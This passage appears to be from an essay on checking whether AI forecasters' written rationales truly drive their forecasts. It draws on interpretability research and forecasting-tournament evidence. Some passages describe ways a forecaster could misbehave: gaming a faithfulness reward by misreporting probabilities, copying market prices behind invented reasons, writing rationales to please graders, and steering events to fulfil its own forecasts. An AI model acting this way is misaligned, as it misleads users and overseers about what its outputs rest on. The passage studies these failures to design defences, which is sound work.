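Bengio's research organisation LawZero is designing Scientist AI, a system whose training would penalise contradictory probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main parts: a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer, which proposes other statements that bear on the answer. The Predictor supplies every probability, whether the system answers directly or averages over the Explainer's statements.

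With the earlier numbers, the forecaster might give a 70% chance of a rate cut when asked directly, while its statements about inflation imply 58%. A squared penalty would be (0.70 − 0.58)² = 0.0144, and training could reduce it by changing any of the four probabilities. The rest of the training objective is supposed to push them towards what the evidence supports, rather than towards whichever matching numbers are easiest to reach.

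Scientist AI would also separate facts from reports. An article about analysts' expectations would enter the training data as "analysts said that May inflation would be 2.8%", and the Explainer would have to evaluate separately whether inflation will be 2.8%. This separation would help with premise records, because a forecaster that merely repeats what people write about central banks could fill a record with claims that have little influence on its forecasts.

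Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible rationale that doesn't support its conclusion would contradict the system's other probabilities, so training would penalise it. That depends on which probabilities the developer compares. For example, the jobs forecaster's copied record looks consistent until a prompt reports inflation of 3.2% and the forecast stays at 58% instead of falling to 25%. Including this prompt in training would add a penalty of (0.58 − 0.25)² = 0.109. To catch such inconsistencies, training has to vary the evidence in the prompts as well as the questions about the same evidence.

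The design is still theoretical. It gives only a set of requirements for converting sources into facts and reports, and the arguments for its accuracy depend on having very large amounts of data and computation. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the Predictor could encode beliefs in a form the Explainer can't put into words.

They rule out rewarding the Predictor, or choosing between versions of it, based on what happens after people receive its forecasts. With such training, a forecaster that can influence a central bank might learn to make its own predictions come true. Later outcomes can still enter the data for a new training run. The live forecasting systems come close to breaking this rule. FutureWorld's small models were unlikely to influence the events they predicted, but a widely followed forecaster trained in the same way might.

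### Teaching a model to describe its own decisions

Another approach is to measure what influences a model and then train it to report the measurements. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character had random weights for five features of the options, such as a condo's ceiling height and size. The models learned these preferences from 50 example choices per character, without seeing the weights.

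The researchers used new choices to estimate the models' actual weights, then asked the models in separate conversations to report them. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without the new preferences had correlations near zero, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models' reports also became more accurate for preferences that nobody had trained into them, such as which cereal they thought Jean Valjean would choose. Accuracy on these rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

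A developer could do the same for forecasts by training the model to report swings measured with varied articles. Correlation alone would be a poor measure of success, because a forecaster that reported twice the true swing for every premise would have a perfect correlation. It would report a 27-point effect as 55 points to the firm with a loan to refinance, so the developer should also score the size of the error.

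It is also unclear what the models learned. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that they may have stored a fact about themselves, such as "I care about ceiling height", and recalled it when asked, instead of monitoring the decision. Similarly, a forecaster's statement that "I pay attention to inflation" could be true in general but false for a forecast the model copied from a betting market.

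In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on something closer to what a premise record needs. In one task, they removed part of a prompt, such as a hint, and recorded whether the target model's answer changed and, if so, to what. They then trained a second model, the explainer, to predict both results without running the test. They also trained explainers to predict the effects of changing the target's activations and to describe what the target's internal features represented.

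A copy of the target model generally explained it better than other models did, even more capable ones. This held in all three kinds of task, which suggests that a model has some useful access to its own workings once it has learned to report on them. Models without this training are much worse at reporting on themselves, as Reber and colleagues found when they had models predict their own cruxes.

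Another experiment shows the same gap between the information a model contains and what it reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the computations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing, but probes could detect the changes from the models' activations with 96% accuracy in one case and 75% in another. A model trained for the task detected changes almost perfectly, including kinds it hadn't seen before.

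A model can learn to make good decisions without learning to report accurately what it relied on. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to make the right choices, but their final faithfulness scores were below zero, where zero is the level expected by chance. In a 32-billion-parameter model, faithfulness rose to 0.83 during training on decisions alone. Developers should therefore measure the accuracy of reports throughout training, since it may change unintentionally. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to describe behaviours they picked up during earlier training. These descriptions could reveal a general habit of copying prices, but the paper leaves open whether the models are introspecting.

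### A reward for the forecast and the record

These ideas suggest a reward that scores both the forecast and the premise record. It is a proposal: the experiments described here haven't tested it on a forecaster. The developer removes the inflation article, and a reader uses the record to predict the new forecast. The reward is the outcome score minus the squared gap between the reader's prediction and the real forecast:

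reward = −(forecast − outcome)² − (predicted new forecast − actual new forecast)²

In the earlier example, A's probability falls to 0.30 and the record implies a new forecast of 0.415. If the bank eventually cuts, the rewards are:

Faithful record, actual new forecast 0.415: −0.1764 − 0 ≈ −0.176

Unfaithful record, actual new forecast 0.56: −0.1764 − 0.0210 ≈ −0.197

The two rollouts no longer get the same reward. On a single question, luck can still outweigh the difference. A rollout that forecasts 70% with an equally misleading record would score about −0.111, better than the faithful rollout. But if the true chance is 58%, forecasting 70% lowers the score by only 0.014 on average, while the misleading record lowers it by 0.021 every time. Over many questions, training would penalise the record more than the 12-point error in the forecast.

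The comparison needs several rollouts with the changed evidence. If the new forecast varies with a standard deviation of six percentage points, a single rollout adds an average penalty of 0.0036 even when the record is accurate. Averaging ten rollouts reduces this to about 0.0004. The removed article should also affect only one premise, because otherwise the reward will penalize accurate records.

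A forecaster could exploit the reward by misreporting A's new probability. If it reports that the probability fell only from 0.60 to about 0.56, its record implies a new forecast of 56%, and the penalty disappears. The developer could have another model estimate the probability of low inflation from the same articles, but the two estimates might differ even when the forecaster reports its own accurately.

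### Changing the report or the forecasting

The forecaster can avoid the penalty honestly in two ways. It can correct its record to give a 61% chance of a cut if A holds and 54% if A fails, which shows that inflation hardly affects its forecast. Or it can keep the record and start using inflation, so that its forecast actually falls to 41.5% without the article. Either way, it scores −0.176 on this question.

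The firm that relies on the forecaster wants the corrected record, because it needs to know how the forecasts it already receives depend on the inflation figure. A developer may prefer to change the forecasts instead if the bank does follow inflation and the forecaster has been ignoring it. Also scoring the forecast made without the article against the real outcome would help determine which change training produces. The real outcome is still a fair test of that forecast, because removing an article only takes information away. If the developer instead replaces 2.8% with a false figure, the real outcome no longer shows what the right forecast would have been.

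Hase and Potts found both effects. With cues, training changed the reports. A simulator that saw only the model's answers did no better after training, so the improvement had to come from the chains of thought. With the related questions on everyday ethics and law, training made the answers easier to predict, and the chains of thought contributed little to the improvement.

A forecaster might become more predictable by ignoring evidence. If it always predicts 58% and gives every premise a swing of zero, its record is perfectly faithful. The outcome score discourages this for important premises. Once the inflation figure is out, ignoring a 55-point swing worsens the score by an average of 0.55² × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.073. But ignoring a 10-point swing worsens it by only 0.0024. If the record's predictions for that premise are typically off by five points, the penalty is 0.0025, so the model gets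 slightly more reward by ignoring the premise than by using it and describing its effect inaccurately. To prevent this, the developer could lower the weight on the second part of the reward.

A developer can change the report without changing the forecasts by leaving the forecaster as it is and training a copy to explain it, as Li and colleagues did. The developer has to retrain the copy after each update to the forecaster. The copy's explanations are predictions about another model, so they need the same tests as any other rationale.

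### Side effects of training for faithfulness

Training for one measure of faithfulness may not improve another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They had three small models write several chains of thought per question, scored each chain on one measure, and trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Then they checked the models on the other measures.

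Four of the measures alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless symbols. Training on one of these measures improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. But training models to respond to added mistakes lowered their score on rewording in 8 of 12 cases. These two measures partly conflict, because a faithful model should change its answer after a mistake but keep it after harmless rewording. Similarly, training a forecaster to react when someone removes an article could also make it wrongly react when someone only rephrases the article.

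Another measure is whether the answer changes after the knowledge behind a reasoning step is removed from the model's parameters. Training on this measure transferred more reliably, improving the other kind of score in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. However, the measure requires access to the parameters, and all the tests used multiple-choice questions. A developer who trains a forecaster by removing articles should therefore check the result with tests not used in training, such as inserting false articles and rewording true ones.

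A model may also learn to write whatever satisfies the checker instead of what drives its forecasts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. Two models that behave identically in training may differ in whether they stay honest in a new situation. Such training may still make a model more honest, but the theorem is a reason to keep testing a trained forecaster, ideally with kinds of evidence that weren't in its training data.

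Forecasts may also become less accurate. Counterfactual simulation training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points, but in FaithMATE accuracy rose on the science questions and barely changed on average on the logic questions. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent the drop. The outcome score in the combined reward is such a reward, but they didn't test this combination.

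## What forecasting tournaments show about stated reasons

People tried rewarding good reasons long before anyone trained an AI forecaster. In forecasting tournaments, thousands of volunteers have estimated the probabilities of world events and written down their reasons. In one tournament, researchers scored some participants only on those reasons.

A tournament organiser posts questions with resolution rules, and participants submit probabilities that they can usually revise until the question closes. Once the answers are known, the organiser ranks participants using a scoring rule such as the Brier score. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, sponsored a series of these tournaments between 2010 and 2020. In many tournaments the organiser also asks for a rationale, but it almost never counts towards the ranking.

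### People against bots in 2026

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series in which AI bots answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. In the Spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The gap was 17.7 points in the first quarter of 2025, 20.0 in the second, and 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.4 to 28.6 points for the second quarter of 2025, so the professionals were clearly ahead then.

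The gap in points is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. If the professionals gave 58% to an event that occurred, the bots would have given it about 47% if they trailed by 20 points, and 57.8% if they trailed by 0.26 points.

Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

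The Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity between AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench also rests on the lack of a clear difference. A test of whether the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was less accurate than the superforecasters gave p = 0.41. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with later systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such a benchmark measures AI against a snapshot of superforecasters' predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

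A second objection, which matters more for stated reasons, is that a forecaster can score well by copying a market price. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A bot that copied the price and added an explanation about inflation would therefore have outscored most of the field, and nobody could tell from its score that the explanation had nothing to do with the forecast.

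Neither tournament scores reasons, even when the organisers ask for them. Metaculus's own bots must describe the status quo, a scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", then write a rationale before giving a probability, but only the probability affects the score.

### What the wording reveals about skill

If good forecasters explain their forecasts differently from bad ones, a rationale could help a reader judge a forecast before the outcome is known. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, looked for such differences on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They analysed 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people, after excluding forecasts whose justifications were very short or mostly quoted other sources.

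The 500 most accurate forecasters wrote longer justifications than the 500 least accurate, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47. They also hedged more, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language and wrote more about the past. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" were signs of a good forecaster, while "it will be" and "there will be" were signs of a bad one. A program given everything a person had written could identify their group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

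The first justification alone was also informative. Zong and colleagues had programs rank new forecasters by that one text, and 68% to 70% of the top 50, depending on the program, belonged to the more accurate half. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast gave 64%, and can't be done until the outcome is known. One justification therefore predicts accuracy roughly as well as one scored forecast does, but both are weak predictors.

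The link between hedging and accuracy depended on the comparison. Zong and colleagues also studied financial analysts' predictions of company earnings, comparing each analyst's accurate notes with the same analyst's inaccurate ones. The accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements. People who hedge often may be better forecasters, but their best forecasts may still be the ones they are most confident about.

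*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) examines two features of rationales that earlier research on judgement had linked to accuracy. The first is the use of comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases that give a base rate. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one participant wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another began to form a comparison class by noting that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second feature is dialectical complexity, the degree to which a text weighs conflicting views, using words such as "however", instead of adding support for one side, using words such as "moreover".

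Programs scored rationales for both features, and the researchers compared each person's average with their accuracy:

| | IARPA tournament, 2019 | Good Judgment Project, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of comparison classes with accuracy | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of dialectical complexity with accuracy | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of tentative wording with accuracy | 0.17 | 0.03 |

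In both tournaments, the first two features predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did. Tentative wording, which Zong and colleagues had found useful, predicted it in only one. The highest figure, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters could also tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. The ticks correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of their rationales. Agreement between the ticks and the program was also poor (0.29).

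People may still know how they forecast, since someone might consider a base rate without writing it down. The program's scores also had a correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings, and in the 2019 data they rose strongly with the length of the text, so some of the program's success may come from giving higher scores for effort. Still, anyone designing a premise record should ask for the base rate itself, such as 21 cuts in 40 meetings, rather than ask whether the forecaster used one.

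None of these correlations shows that the stated reasons produced the forecasts. Skilled people tend to explain their forecasts carefully, but one of them could reach 58% by intuition and only then write a paragraph about past rate cuts.

### Rewarding people for their reasons

The Good Judgment Project directly tested rewarding forecasters for their reasons in a ten-month experiment that began in August 2014. The researchers gave 1,850 people the same training and up to 137 questions, then randomly assigned them to be judged in one of three ways: only on accuracy (outcome accountability), only on how they went about forecasting (process accountability), or equally on both (a hybrid).

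Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful each rationale was and how well it applied the training. Each rationale had about eleven raters on average, and they didn't see the author's probability.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each of the three groups and calculated Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, double the ordinary one, where lower is better. The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30, and the process group, which was rewarded only for good forecasting practice, 0.33. Among individual forecasters, the process group's disadvantage was small and grew over the season, while the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group.

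The result is surprising because the guidelines seemed good. In all three groups, people who reported applying them more often were more accurate. But rewarding people for applying the guidelines didn't make them as accurate as rewarding accuracy did. Perhaps people who look up base rates unprompted are also careful in ways the score didn't measure. Or people under process accountability may have followed the guidelines even when doing so didn't help.

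The rewards did lead people to write more. In Karvetski and colleagues' data from that year, trained individuals working alone averaged 46 words per rationale, while those under process accountability averaged 62 and had almost the same accuracy. In teams, process accountability raised the average from 54 words to 73, again with no gain in accuracy.

This isn't evidence against every reward for reasons, because the raters judged whether a rationale was useful and well argued and couldn't know whether it was faithful. A forecaster who ignored inflation could have earned full marks for a good paragraph about it. The reward proposed earlier for AI forecasters would test faithfulness by removing an article and checking whether the forecast moves as the record implies. The hybrid group's results at least suggest that adding a second target need not reduce individuals' accuracy much.

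The effects of accountability also vary with the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgement on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of chance, and sometimes made it worse.

### Whether rationales help their readers

In the 2014 experiment, forecasters who read others' rationales changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of viewings of rationales from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. These changes made the forecasts more accurate 85% of the time.

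That is good evidence that people can learn from one another's reasons. The process group had learned to write rationales that persuaded more readers, but the accuracy gained per change was about the same for all three groups. A forecaster judged by how often it changes readers' minds could likewise improve its score by becoming more persuasive, without understanding the central bank any better.

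In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreement about AI, many hours of engagement with worried experts raised the sceptical superforecasters' probability of an existential catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics may have been stubborn, or they may have already known the arguments and judged them correctly. The forecasts don't show which, because the question doesn't resolve until 2100.

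AI assistants can also make people's forecasts more accurate. Even GPT-4, an older model, can do this with a prompt based on superforecasters' rules. However, an assistant can provide missing facts and a probability as well as reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, an experimenter could show one group "58%" and another "58%" with a premise record, then compare their forecasts. A third group should get a record with a false swing for inflation. If readers trust the false record as much as the accurate one, the record has raised their confidence without helping them spot the error.

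### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get more useful reasons from experts by asking them for events instead of arguments. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which experts consider a question about the distant future and name the earlier events that would most change their answer. The result is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on others. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), 21 AI experts and a group of skilled forecasters took part. The question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

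The researchers choose between candidate events by estimating each one's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the distant question from finding out whether the event happened. A premise record already contains the numbers needed for this calculation.

For the June rate cut, premise A (May inflation below 3%) has a value of 0.224 bits, on the scale used earlier for market cruxes. An oracle who simply revealed the bank's decision would be worth:

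−0.58 × log₂(0.58) − 0.42 × log₂(0.42) = 0.981 bits

Learning the inflation figure is therefore worth about 23% as much as learning the answer itself.

For a distant and unlikely catastrophe, even dramatic news is worth much less. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 1% chance. An event with a 10% chance of happening by 2030 would raise that to 5%, and its absence would lower it to about 0.56%. Learning whether the event will happen is worth only 0.0075 bits, because it probably won't, and the catastrophe would remain unlikely if it did. That is 9% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The percentage is better than bits for comparing premises across questions, because the number of bits available depends on how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with.

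The same numbers can show where two people disagree. The inflation forecaster and the jobs forecaster both give a 58% chance of a cut, but A is worth 0.224 bits to the inflation forecaster and nothing to the jobs forecaster. The institute also calculates a value of discrimination, which is how far two people expect an answer to bring their forecasts together. The answer to A would move these two forecasts apart, because only the inflation forecaster would change theirs.

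The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another use for these numbers. A reader can keep a forecaster's structure but put in their own probabilities, and so learn from the record without having to trust the final forecast. Someone who accepts the inflation forecaster's 80% and 25% but thinks low inflation has only a 40% chance would get 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 47%, instead of the forecaster's 58%.

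In a test of the method, eight superforecasters gave conditional forecasts for questions from the trees and for the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Eight people is a small sample, and the measure depends on how much they said each answer would change their forecasts. Nobody has yet seen whether their forecasts will change that much. A sceptic could say that every tree question would change their forecast a lot, then find reasons in 2030 not to change it.

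These swings are also conditional, so they don't show what would happen if someone brought the event about. IARPA's FOCUS programme approached that problem by using simulated worlds to test counterfactual forecasts, or forecasts of what would have happened if something had been different. In a simulation, researchers can change one thing, run events again and compare the result with the prediction. To test the inflation forecaster's causal forecast of 70%, they could impose low inflation in a thousand runs of a simulated central bank and count how often it cut rates. The result would apply only to the simulated bank, so it would test a forecaster's ability to work out causes rather than its knowledge of any real committee.

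### The case for publishing the reasoning

Some forecasters argue that tournaments discard their most valuable product, which is the facts participants gather and the small models of how the world works that they build and correct. Tournaments publish a median forecast instead. For example, when fifty superforecasters assessed the origins of Covid-19, the published analysis mentioned that they had used base rates and scientific evidence but did not specify which.

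On this view, tournament incentives cause the problem. A tournament needs dozens of questions to separate skill from luck, so participants do best by getting each forecast roughly right and moving on. One elite forecaster called it a "dirty secret" that the winners are the people who spend the most time. Someone who spends half a day studying how each Supreme Court justice has voted in similar cases may gain a little accuracy on one question and fall behind on thirty others.

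Explaining a crowd's median forecast is a further problem, because no one person's reasoning produced it. If half the crowd reasons from inflation and half from jobs, no single explanation describes the median of 58%. These critics propose publishing the facts with their sources, the reasons, and a model with numbers that readers can change. They also want people who disagree to write a shared account, as pairs of opponents did in a 2019 contest, where four of the eight pairs reached a common conclusion.

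De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI can quickly explain why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. Decision makers need to know this, and convening people to answer every such question is often too slow and expensive. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, and some of the critics of bare probabilities also sell forecasts that come with reasons, so they aren't neutral. Their claim that decision makers need reasons is still plausible. A firm with a loan to refinance can't do much with a forecast of 58% if it doesn't know that an inflation figure is due eight days before the bank meets.

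Sceptics reply that numbers alone are often enough. People use weather forecasts without studying atmospheric physics because the forecasts have a good record. Readers can also tell from bare probabilities when opinion has shifted, and where forecasters disagree and a conversation would be worthwhile. Writing out reasons takes time that might be better spent on another forecast.

AI weakens the objection that rationales take too long to write, since a model can write one in seconds. But it strengthens the objection that rationales won't satisfy people who distrust forecasts. Some of the demand for reasons may come from these people, and they may now complain that the model made up the reasons. They would have a point unless someone had checked the reasons against the forecast.

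One of the sceptics proposed a useful test for distinguishing a forecasting rationale from general research, which is whether it is tightly linked to the predicted number. Readers can't verify that link in most published rationales. They can now search Bright Line Watch's collection of AI rationales, and Metaculus produces AI summaries of its forecasters' comments. Both give readers more to think about, but a summary of many people's comments can't faithfully explain how their median forecast came about.

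### From people to models

The findings about wording are the least likely to carry over from people to language models. A person who cites a base rate, such as 21 cuts in 40 meetings, has usually had to look it up, so citing it is a sign of effort. A model can easily generate such a sentence, along with a "however" and a note of caution, and may do so because its training text included good forecasters' writing. Describing the status quo and a scenario for each outcome also stops distinguishing good bots from bad ones when every bot is instructed to do it. Asking models to follow superforecasters' habits doesn't reliably make them as accurate, either. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a long prompt written by superforecasters, and it made models' forecasts slightly worse.

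A researcher could measure these correlations again for AI, but would have to measure them separately between models and between rollouts of the same model. Zong and colleagues' result on hedging shows why. Cautious models might be better forecasters overall, even if each model's most confident rollouts were its best.

The accountability result probably carries over better to AI forecasters, because training also works through rewards. Volunteers under process accountability learned within months to write more persuasive rationales that were no more informative. A model trained on readers' approval gets far more feedback than those volunteers did and has no separate incentive to give the true explanation, so it may write the whole rationale to please the reader.

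Like people whose ticked boxes poorly match their written rationales, models often misreport what influenced them. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, they named the attribute with the greatest influence on their choices only 61% of the time. But researchers can investigate a model's mistake in ways they can't with a person. Someone who has read that analysts expect inflation of 2.8% can't unread it, and asking them for a second forecast mostly tests whether they remember the first and are willing to change it. Researchers can rerun a model without the article, ten times if necessary, and get forecasts that the article couldn't have influenced.

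## Scoring the stated premises

Rerunning a forecaster without an article can show that it relies on a premise, but the user has to wait for events to learn whether the premise is right. Suppose the statistics office reports on 10 June that May inflation was 3.2%, and on 18 June the bank leaves its rate unchanged. The 58% forecast of a cut gets a Brier score of 0.336, which is poor, but the score alone doesn't show what went wrong.

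The premise record helps to locate the error. The forecaster gave premise A, that inflation would be below 3%, a probability of 0.60. It failed, so it scores 0.60² = 0.36. The forecaster also gave a 25% chance of a cut if A failed. The bank did not cut, so that conditional forecast scores 0.25² = 0.0625, which is good. In this case the error was in the inflation premise, and the stated link between inflation and the bank's decision held up.

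### What one outcome can show

June could have gone four ways:

| Inflation | Bank | Forecast of 58% | Premise A (60%) | Conditional forecast that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Cuts | 0.176 | 0.16 | 80%: 0.04 |
| Below 3% | Holds | 0.336 | 0.16 | 80%: 0.64 |
| 3% or more | Cuts | 0.176 | 0.36 | 25%: 0.5625 |
| 3% or more | Holds | 0.336 | 0.36 | 25%: 0.0625 |

The overall forecast scores equally well whenever the bank cuts. But if the bank cuts despite high inflation, the forecaster was right for the wrong reason, which only the premise scores show.

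One case proves little, however. Even if 60% was exactly the right probability for A, A would fail four times in ten. The good score for the 25% is also weak evidence. The jobs forecaster ignores inflation, so it gave the bank a 42% chance of holding whatever the inflation figure was. The inflation forecaster gave it a 75% chance once inflation came in high. The bank's decision to hold therefore favours the inflation forecaster by 75 to 42, or less than two to one.

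With a hundred similar records, about forty would end in the high-inflation branch, and the share of cuts among them would have a standard error of about 7 points. That is enough to distinguish a true rate of 25% from one of 58%, but only just enough to distinguish 25% from 40%. A bank that meets eight times a year would take more than twelve years to produce a hundred records, so a user would have to pool premises from many subjects.

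Nobody can score the 80%, because inflation wasn't below 3%. The forecaster could have written 99% and received the same scores for June. Scoring still rewards honest estimates, because the forecaster must give them before anyone knows which branch will happen, but the reward is weak for unlikely branches. The record gives a 2% chance of a financial crisis and a 95% chance of a cut if one breaks out. If the right chance of a cut were 50%, the mistake would worsen the score by an average of only 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.50)² ≈ 0.004 per question.

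### Comparing the reasons with later events

Scoring a record covers only the premises the forecaster listed. To look for important events that forecasters miss, *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasters' reasoning with an account that AI agents wrote after the outcome was known.

The evaluation used 345 questions that had already resolved. Each forecaster received a simulated date, usually halfway through the period the question covered, and could search only articles published before that date. In some settings the forecaster also drew a causal graph, a diagram of dated events with arrows showing what leads to what. Other agents then read the later coverage, drew a reference graph, and rated how strongly each event had affected the outcome. The five highest-rated events were the key events. A forecaster recovered a key event if its own graph contained a similarly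 worded event dated within seven days of it.

| Setting | Correct answers | Key events recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.7% | No graph |
| No search, causal graph | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | No graph |
| Search, causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| Search until the day before resolution, causal graph | 74.7% | 14.4% |

These averages cover six models on up to 120 of the questions, excluding those that opened before a model's training data ended. Search clearly helped. When the models also drew a graph, correct answers fell from 361 to 338 out of 525, but this count may exaggerate the harm. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by nine points with the graph, while its Brier score worsened only from 0.181 to 0.182.

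A recovery rate of 9.8% means the forecasters missed about nine key events in ten. This is partly because the test is strict. Key events can fall after the simulated date, in which case the forecaster has to predict them to within a week. Comparing events by meaning instead of shared words raises the rate to 14.2%. Word matching can also inflate the rate by pairing events with opposite meanings.

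The reference graphs also contain mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 336 of 492 events (68.3%). They rejected 113 because the cited article didn't support the event (60), the date was wrong (27), or the event appeared to be fabricated (26). They left the other 43 undecided. A forecaster could therefore lose credit for omitting an event that never happened. The reviewers also didn't check every causal link.

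With search and a graph, correct forecasts recovered 10.8% of key events and incorrect ones 8.0%. The difference is small, and matching later events wouldn't show that the graph produced the forecast. A forecaster that copies a betting market's price could draw a graph containing the inflation figure, the governor's speech and the June meeting. All three events could then happen even though none had affected its 58% forecast. To test whether an event affected the forecast, Chi and colleagues would have to remove the evidence for it and check whether the probability changed.

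### Grading the reasoning and isolating its parts

A language model can also grade the reasoning directly. Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on live prediction-market questions, does this. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, had Claude Sonnet 4 give each forecaster a mark from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- its choice of sources
- the evidence it took from them
- how it combined that evidence
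- how well the reasoning supported the probability
- how well it recognised uncertainty

GPT-5 averaged 3.88 and Llama 4 Scout 2.68. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same on extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored almost a point higher on combining it.

To check Claude's grading, people marked 170 predictions using the same rubric, without seeing Claude's marks or which model had written each prediction. Their marks differed from Claude's by an average of 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the dimension, and more than 94% were within one point. This suggests that Claude applies the rubric much as people do, though neither can tell from the text whether a rationale is faithful.

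That is a serious limitation here, because the forecasters also received the market price. They did only slightly worse on average with the price alone than with the price and the news, so a forecaster that copied the price could earn high marks. Asking models for the structured reasoning that Claude graded barely changed their Brier scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that this prompt mainly produces a summary.

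Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, for example, the market put Madrid's chance of winning at about 74%. GPT-4o lowered this to 70%, citing Madrid's line-up problems and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same sources, raised it to 79%, citing Madrid's quality and an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. Both explanations are reasonable, and a grader could score both well without learning why one model moved down and the other up.

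An experiment can show more than a grade. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, separated research from judgement at FutureSearch. Four models forecast 1,417 questions from late 2025, first doing their own research in a frozen collection of web pages and then using research summaries that were the same for every model. The Brier scores were:

| Model | Own research | Same summaries |
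|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was best when it did its own research, but Gemini was best with the shared summaries. Opus's lead therefore seems to come from finding better evidence, not from judging it better. The test doesn't fully separate the two, since choosing what to read next also takes judgement.

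Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 questions on which Opus had done badly, either outright or compared with a stronger system. They found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In one case, Opus gave a 72% chance of a new national strike by Nigerian university staff, which did not take place. It relied heavily on the union president's threat of total action. Opus had also read during its research that the union would meet again before deciding, but it left this condition out of its final analysis.

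In another case, Opus gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling bill. The forecast left out a premise, that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. The bill passed in October. A second run found the summit but gave it too little weight, and its forecast was still only 35%.

Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts didn't review questions that Opus got right for the wrong reason. Researchers could find some of those cases with little effort by using premise scores to pick out good forecasts whose conditional forecasts scored badly.

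### Replaying a world with one thing changed

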